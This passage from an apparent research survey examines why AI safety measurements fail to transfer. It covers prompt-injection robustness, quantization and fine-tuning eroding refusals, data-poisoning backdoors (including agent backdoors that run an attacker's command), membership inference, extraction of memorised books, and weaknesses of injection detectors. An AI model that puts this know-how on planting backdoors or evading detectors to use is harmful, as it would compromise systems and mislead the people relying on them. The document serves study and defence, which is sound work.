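| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 12.0% | 14.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
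| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.43% | 0.39% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards, browser | 0.5% | 0% | VentureBeat |

The Kimi K2 result is weak evidence that reasoning helps a model resist attacks. It concerns one model, each attack ran only once, and the two versions may differ in more than the reasoning setting. Some of the attacks were included because they had beaten Kimi K2 with reasoning on during the competition. This should have raised the attack success rate for that version, yet its rate was lower than with reasoning off.

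Differences in reasoning settings also complicate the competition's ranking. Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, therefore ran in a different mode from most of its rivals. A test in one mode is a poor guide to the other, since some models are more vulnerable with reasoning on and others less.

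### System prompts

An operator's system prompt gives the model additional instructions to balance against the user's, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic publishes results for its models both without a system prompt, as developers first receive them, and with the system prompt used in its consumer app.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, consumer app |
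|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |

For Opus 5, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response fell by 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The difference was larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 69% of test cases without the prompt and 90% in the app.

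The system prompt may not explain the whole difference. Opus 5 always reasons in the app, while its results without a system prompt combine runs with and without reasoning. Anthropic had also revised the prompt to correct faults it had found in testing, so another company's prompt might help less or not at all.

The ranking of the models also changes. Opus 4.8 is safer than Sonnet 5 without a system prompt but less safe in the app, and both differences are larger than the published margins of error. A developer choosing between them for a new product would learn little from the app's results.

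### Compression

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight. To save memory, many people run a compressed, or quantized, copy, often with 4 bits per weight. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values within its group, which introduces small errors throughout the network. These errors barely affect most answers but, like a change of seed, they can change whether the model complies with or refuses a borderline request.

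Results from 2024 were already mixed on how compressing a model affects its safety. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that 8-bit copies stayed as safe as the originals, while 4-bit copies tended to be less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews other work from that period, including a finding that moderate compression could make jailbreaks less successful.

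Some recent studies found large losses in safety after quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, ordinary answers stayed as good or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format common on laptops, the refusal rate changed by at most 3 points. The results depended on automated judges, but a second judge did not change any of the nine classifications.

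Other studies found little effect. Prasad and Pal also used AWQ, and seven of their nine models were no easier to attack after 4-bit compression. The clearest exception was the weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Beam, a far larger model with 501 billion parameters, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of compression. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit compression reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, while the five models' rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

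Kaya's experiment helps to explain the disagreement. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main tests in advance. In one test, Kaya forced each model to begin its reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, then measured how often it continued with harmful content. For Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit compression raised that rate from 18.0% to 24.2%, as scored by an automated judge. When Kaya labelled replies without knowing whether the original or the compressed model had written them, the rise was 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The other two models showed no significant change.

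The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let each model begin its own reply. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so compression had not made it better at recognising harm. Neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Qwen3-4B showed a significant change.

To find out whether any error of the same size would have had these effects, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise. The altered models moved by up to several points in either direction, but the average was close to zero. Kaya also scaled the real errors, giving models with weights

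W + λE,

where λ = 1 is the ordinary compressed copy and λ = −1 reverses every error. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to λ, and reversing the errors reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, not just on the number of bits. A safety test of one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about a copy made by another method, at least for small models.

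Kaya's 8-bit copies were a useful control. Their overall rates in the forced test changed by at most about a point, but the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of individual requests. A developer would miss these changes by comparing only the rates, but would overestimate the effect by counting every changed label as damage.

The choice of judge can also create an apparent effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Measured with a keyword detector, 4-bit compression reduced refusals by 4.7 points. The increase in harmful compliance, corrected using human labels, was only 2.6 points, partly because a response can fail to refuse without giving harmful help.

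All these studies concern attacks that were not designed for the compressed copy. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) developed strings that were harmless to the full Qwen3-4B but jailbroke compressed versions of it. An accurate finding that compression leaves the average unchanged therefore does not rule out attacks that work only on the compressed copy.

### Further fine-tuning

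Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, usually to adapt it to a task. Unlike compression, it changes the weights to alter behaviour, and it doesn't protect refusals unless the developer adds safety examples. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8% with as few as ten malicious examples. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data weakened safety training.

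Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied fine-tuning on harmless data in more detail. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They measured how many of 440 harmful requests each saved version fulfilled.

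Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful answers in every combination of model and dataset. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests in runs that deliberately differed only in their random seed. A developer who trained and tested only one version could therefore conclude that a method was better when the seed had caused the difference.

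To find the cause, the researchers replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers Llama had written. Training on these did far less damage, and one version was slightly safer than the original after the first pass. Both experiments used the same questions and training method, so most of the damage must have come from the content or style of the human-written answers.

These are small models, and developers of larger ones may protect them better. But the increases were consistent enough that a company shouldn't rely on the original model's safety results after fine-tuning, even if its own data contains nothing harmful.

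### Different hosts

Several companies may host the same open model under the same name. Each chooses its own hardware, software and numerical precision, often without telling customers. The evidence that these choices affect safety is indirect, because it comes from studies of the techniques hosts use, not from comparisons of hosts.

One technique compresses the key–value cache, the memory in which a model keeps its calculations about the conversation so far, by storing the numbers at lower precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of language quality barely changed. The precision at which refusals fell sharply varied so much between models that no setting was safe for all of them. Other techniques simplify the calculations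 inside the network, and *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports that seven of these consistently reduced safety across ten models.

Hosts process requests from different customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change a customer's result. Abbas and colleagues found that one common 8-bit compression method gave different answers depending on which other items were in the batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batch changed at least 57% as many answers as compressing the model had. Most of the answers were to multiple-choice questions, so the study does not show how often refusals would change.

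The software used to compress a model also matters. Kaya compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B that different programs had compressed to 5 bits per weight. One was more likely than the original to continue harmful replies, while the other was not. To check whether a published safety result applies to a particular host, a customer can send that host the original test requests and compare the results.

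### A small test grid

Suppose a team wants to know how temperature, reasoning and precision affect a model's vulnerability to one attack. Two values for each setting give eight combinations. The invented results below show what the team would find if it tested all eight.

| Reasoning | Precision | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 16-bit | 2% (default) | 3% |
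| On | 16-bit | 4% | 5% |
| Off | 4-bit | 3% | 4% |
| On | 4-bit | 20% | 21% |

A team that tested only the default settings would report a rate of 2%. If it then changed each of the three settings on its own, it would find rates of 3% or 4%. Adding up the increases would suggest a rate of 6% with all three changed, but the true rate is 21%.

The difference is due to an interaction, which means that the effect of one setting depends on another. At temperature 0, the interaction between reasoning and precision is

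20 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 15 percentage points.

Real interactions between settings may be smaller. Prasad and Pal tested 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature, and found that compression and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. But that result covers only two settings, and Kaya found a clear interaction between compression and the type of attack. Compression lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10 points, but this drop almost disappeared when the same prompts came with a forced opening to the reply.

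Testing all eight cells need not take more responses than changing one setting at a time. With 800 responses, a team could collect 200 in each of four cells or 100 in each of eight. The four-cell design would estimate each setting's effect by comparing 200 responses with 200. The full grid would compare 400 with 400, because each value of a setting appears in half of the cells. If the responses are independent, the full grid would also measure the 15-point interaction, which the four-cell design could not detect, with a standard error of about 3.6 points.

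## Training data and model size

Testing a change to the training data means training another model, which is expensive, so researchers usually experiment on small ones. Developers then have to judge whether a finding holds for a much larger model trained on different text. In data poisoning, two reasonable ways of extrapolating from a small experiment lead to opposite conclusions about whether large models are hard to attack.

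### A fixed share or a fixed number

Most poisoning studies try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "efficiency" for the relationship between the amount of poisoned data and the attack's success. Researchers can express that amount as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents. Either measure works for a single corpus, but a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows.

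In earlier work on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge corpus, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that corpus, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more documents as models grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Extra runs trained the two smallest model sizes on half or twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger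 appeared in its input.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The table compares 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) with 0.1% of the corpus in the standard runs.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
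| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the old assumption would have overestimated the attacker's task by a factor of more than 600.

The number of documents this attack needs is accurately described as "near-constant", but the results don't show that it is exactly constant. At every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 worked, so the minimum could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest model and the largest without the experiment detecting it. The results do rule out the attack needing a fixed share of the training data, because the minimum would then have risen by a factor of about 22.

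One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison in a larger corpus. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when a model of the same size trained on half or twice as much text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, with poison that made it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

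A determined attacker may be able to control a fixed share of a model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. But attackers with far less access could supply 250 documents.

### Poisoning an agent

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

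In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

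| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that occurs naturally in a user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker has to insert | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Larger models were clearly more vulnerable. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the share and the number of poisoned documents always changed together, and the experiment can't show which of them matters for this behaviour.

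Hu and colleagues also tested the largest model with less poison, using the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. A similar amount of poison was much less effective at planting a command that survived post-training than at causing gibberish, although the studies also used different triggers, corpora and measures of success.

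The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. At the original dose, the comparison run reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%. A dose 20 times the smallest produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts, which the researchers attribute to chance.

The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. With a different style, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A developer who tested only the weaker style could have concluded that models of this size resist the attack.

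### Removing a backdoor

Post-training on clean data did little to remove the agent backdoor. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference optimisation deactivated a backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage.

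Both studies took their preference data from the same collection, which is used to train models to avoid harmful answers. The backdoor that disappeared had made models give harmful answers, so the clean data trained models directly against this behaviour. The agent backdoor involved computer commands, which probably had little to do with the preference data. If this explains the difference, a developer can't assume that general safety training will remove a backdoor for an unrelated behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

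Ordinary capability tests don't reveal the poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Filtering the corpus helps less if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, whatever the corpus size. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500, which is still tiny compared with a web-scale corpus. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, because this doesn't require finding the poisoned documents or recognising the trigger.

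### When the share matters

Some poisoning does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to a model's general quality instead of a backdoor. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

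where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the corpus grows tenfold, ε falls tenfold and the damage falls by a factor of 10^a. For this outcome, more clean data is a defence.

Even this rule does not transfer directly between models. Both C and a increased with model size at a comparable stage of training, and both drifted as training continued. A simple theory predicts a = 2 for every model, because a small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting the loss rises with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so this theory can't supply the missing values for an untested model.

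### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People also use it to look for copyrighted works or leaked test questions. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so in the simplest version the attacker scores each text by how well the model predicts it and classifies those above a threshold as members.

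A fair test of membership inference needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Few developers set aside a random sample of their data for this purpose, so researchers have often assembled the two groups after a model's release. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. An attack can do well on this test by detecting how old the events are, even if it can't tell whether the model trained on the page.

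Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used classifiers that never query the model to expose the problem. On WikiMIA, checking the dates in each text identified 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. A classifier based on which words appeared in the text did much better. The table shows four of the eight datasets they examined, two of which (arXiv and Gutenberg) they rebuilt because the originals were not public.

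| Dataset | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found by best published attack | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month apart | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Even a gap of one month changed the topics of scientific papers, with terms such as "GPT-4" suddenly becoming common. Training-set members and non-members also differed in ways other than date. In LAION-MI, the non-members were captions that the dataset's creators had translated into English, and a few characters, including two Russian letters, were much more common in the members' captions. A second review titled *SoK*, on membership inference, found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it examined. Similar differences can also inflate the scores of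 attack detectors.

These results show that the tests could not distinguish attacks that detect training data from attacks that only detect when a text was written. The published attacks may still have extracted some information from the models.

### Stronger tests of membership

Random assignment solves this problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned texts from the same sources to be left out of their models' training data or inserted 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, using the best of four simple attacks in each case. Results are given as AUCs, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

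| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Membership inference works well on text that a model was trained on many times and hardly at all on text it was trained on once. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the task is difficult because models usually train on each text only once, among an enormous number of others, and because text outside the training data often shares many phrases with text in it.

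Weak attacks could also explain the earlier poor results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore scaled up LiRA, one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. LiRA compares the target model with many reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to about 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target had trained for one pass on a normal amount of data. After ten passes through the same data, the AUC for one model reached 0.797.

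An AUC can also make an attack look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If half of the texts are members, 91% of the flagged texts were in the training data. If only one text in 100 is a member, the figure falls to 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell substantially when the proportion of members was realistic, especially for models trained to avoid overfitting. LiRA's scores were still useful for ranking texts by risk.

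### How much text a model can reproduce

Extraction goes further than membership inference by getting a model to reproduce its training text. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. But Hayes and colleagues calculated that a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts.

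Repeating a text in the training data makes it easier to extract, but the effect depends on the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions, so increasing both model size and data has opposing effects on memorisation. Smaller models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout.

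This dilution contrasts with the near-constant number of documents needed for a gibberish backdoor. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because a backdoor counts as successful once its effect passes a threshold, while memorisation tests can detect small changes in how strongly a model has memorised a passage. The poisoned documents also all train the model on one simple rule, whereas a private text may contain many unrelated details. Allowing for dilution could therefore give a correct estimate of the privacy risk for a password but a wrong estimate of the backdoor risk in the same model.

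How much text a model can reproduce also depends heavily on the particular work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The table shows how much of two novels the models could reproduce with a probability of at least 1%.

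| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

An average would hide this variation, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained both novels. Size does not explain the variation, because the two Llama models are almost equally large. The small Pythia model had also memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, counting only text that a model would reproduce at least half the time.

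Cooper and colleagues also tested the method on books published after the Llama models were trained, a kind of control that early membership tests lacked. They could extract only standard copyright notices and popular quotations.

Famous books may be easier to extract because copies and quotations appear across the web. Wei and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since models memorised popular and obscure books about equally well when they appeared equally often in the inserted data. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised popular books only slightly better.

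Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial models, mostly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. For the 11 copyrighted books they tried, most attempts recovered no more than 10%. Heavy memorisation by one model therefore helped identify books to test on another, but did not reliably predict how much text could be extracted.

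A low figure does not necessarily mean that a commercial model has memorised little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly reflects its safeguards. The researchers also used different settings for each model and warn against using the percentages to rank them.

### When a trend applies to a larger model

Comparing only two model sizes can suggest a trend that a third would contradict. When Hayes and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, LiRA's AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. The first two results alone suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, while the middle two suggest the opposite. When they instead gave every model the same data and repeated the experiment 16 times, vulnerability rose steadily with size. It is therefore hard to apply a scaling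 result without knowing whether the data grew with the model.

Testing several corpora and model families helps show whether a trend is specific to one developer's methods. *CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner groups of members and non-members for two open model families, and checks them with classifiers that never query the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that covers pretraining, mid-training and post-training for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Its findings also held for OLMo 3 and models from other families, so they are a better starting point for an untested model than results from OLMo 2 alone.

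A stated trend also lets readers calculate how far a finding might stretch. Suppose that the minimum number of documents for the gibberish backdoor grows as D^k, where D is the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues' results allow growth by a factor of at most 2.5 while D rises by a factor of about 22, so k can be at most

log 2.5 / log 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as Souly and colleagues' largest model. If the trend continued that far, an attacker would need at most about 840 poisoned documents, whereas poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take almost 9 million. Even if the estimate of 840 is too low by a large factor, the attacker would still need less than a 0.1% share. The estimate applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues' agent experiments can't be used to estimate k because all their models were trained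 on the same amount of text.

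## Attack detectors tested on unseen datasets

Tests of attack detectors have a weakness similar to that of early membership tests, which were misleading because members and non-members differed in date or style. A detector is a separate classifier that screens inputs before the main model acts on them. It scores each input, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. Some detectors use only the text, while others, called probes, use the main model's internal state as it processes the text. Both kinds can miss attacks and flag harmless inputs.

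### Why a random split flatters a detector

Developers usually combine attacks and harmless prompts from several public datasets, train the detector on most of the prompts and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different test portions until every prompt has been used for testing. If the split is random, the training and test portions both contain prompts from every dataset. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

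Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained and tested the same text classifier with two ways of splitting the data. Accuracy was 100% with a random split, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The second split kept three types of attack out of training, mainly encoded instructions and instructions broken into pieces. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% a detector would get by labelling every prompt an attack. The withheld types made up 60% of the attacks in that test, so a different mix would have given a different accuracy.

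### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A stricter test keeps whole datasets out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method, called leave-one-dataset-out testing, to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and ordinary text such as company emails. The detectors were simple probes on the internal states of four open models. The test had four steps:

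1. Remove one dataset completely.
2. Train a new detector on all the others.
3. Use it to score every sample in the removed dataset.
4. Put that dataset back, remove the next one, and repeat until every dataset has had a turn.

Fomin treated two closely related datasets as one, which left 17 rounds. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. As in the membership tests, the AUC is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, which here means scoring the attack above the harmless input.

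| Model the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on unseen datasets | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. For Llama, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of pairs that the detector ranked wrongly rose from one in 250 to about one in 11.

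The AUC on unseen datasets combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors, and those scores may not be on the same scale. This could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell within individual datasets. On six datasets with official test sets, the Llama detector was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points less accurate when the whole dataset was left out of training, although the samples in the two tests were not identical. The results also depended on the model. A Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in tool outputs, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

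Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which is a reason for caution about the paper's comparisons with other companies' detectors. This affiliation is less of a concern for the main result, because that result makes Fomin's own detectors look worse.

### Shortcuts and missing examples

Fomin tested whether the datasets were easy to tell apart by training a classifier to name the source of each sample. It was right 96.6% of the time. Choosing among the 18 datasets at random would have been right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest about 14%.

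Fomin then looked for features that helped the detector only because of a particular dataset. This analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The detector gives each feature a coefficient, or weight. If w is a feature's weight after training on everything and w₋ᵢ is its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is

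r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w across all the datasets.

Here is an invented example with three datasets.

| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Without dataset 1 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Without dataset 2 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| Without dataset 3 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| Retention | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Feature A is almost useless without dataset 2, while feature B remains useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

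Low retention does not prove that a feature is an artefact. A feature that correctly recognises instructions hidden in tool outputs would also lose its weight if the only dataset with such attacks were left out. Removing the 14 shortcuts identified for Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, changing the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the detector so that its features did not reveal which dataset an input came from. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best identified the dataset. This improved accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but reduced accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Deleting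 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset probably also carry information about whether an input is an attack.

Missing examples are another likely cause of the gap. Fomin found that accuracy on the two datasets of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% when each was left out separately to 44.6% when both were left out together. Akhi found that adding 24 examples of the two main withheld attack types raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%, and that adding more brought no clear improvement.

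Training on the 24 examples also made the detector much more likely to flag harmless encoded text. On a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, the share it correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A developer who adds a new kind of attack to the training data therefore also needs to add harmless text in the same form.

Adding examples of one attack family can also make a detector worse at catching others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of known attacks and harmless prompts. They replaced some of the known attacks with examples of a family that MTK usually missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both the target family and the others.

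### Disguised attacks and over-blocking

Detectors can also fail on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on ordinary held-out data and several harder sets. On the ordinary data, their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.

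The same detector blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that came from public collections and mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts. It also blocked 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so these rates are much higher than a product would see in ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rate on the ordinary harmless test prompts was 1.2%.

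Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. The false alarm rate on the test prompts they had written themselves fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts barely changed, at 31.0%. Adding only 100, 200 or 300 prompts did no better on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on the prompts Shire and Kim wrote would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from the public collections would have worked better.

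Results on disguised attacks depend on the detector's training data. Shire and Kim's best detector caught almost 99% of attacks disguised by changes to individual characters, but its training data included the same kinds of disguise, so this result is not evidence about unfamiliar ones. Akhi's classifier was trained without encoded attacks and caught only 18.2% of them. The two studies used different disguises and training data, so the difference between their results does not isolate the effect of training on similar disguises.

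### Why a threshold does not carry over

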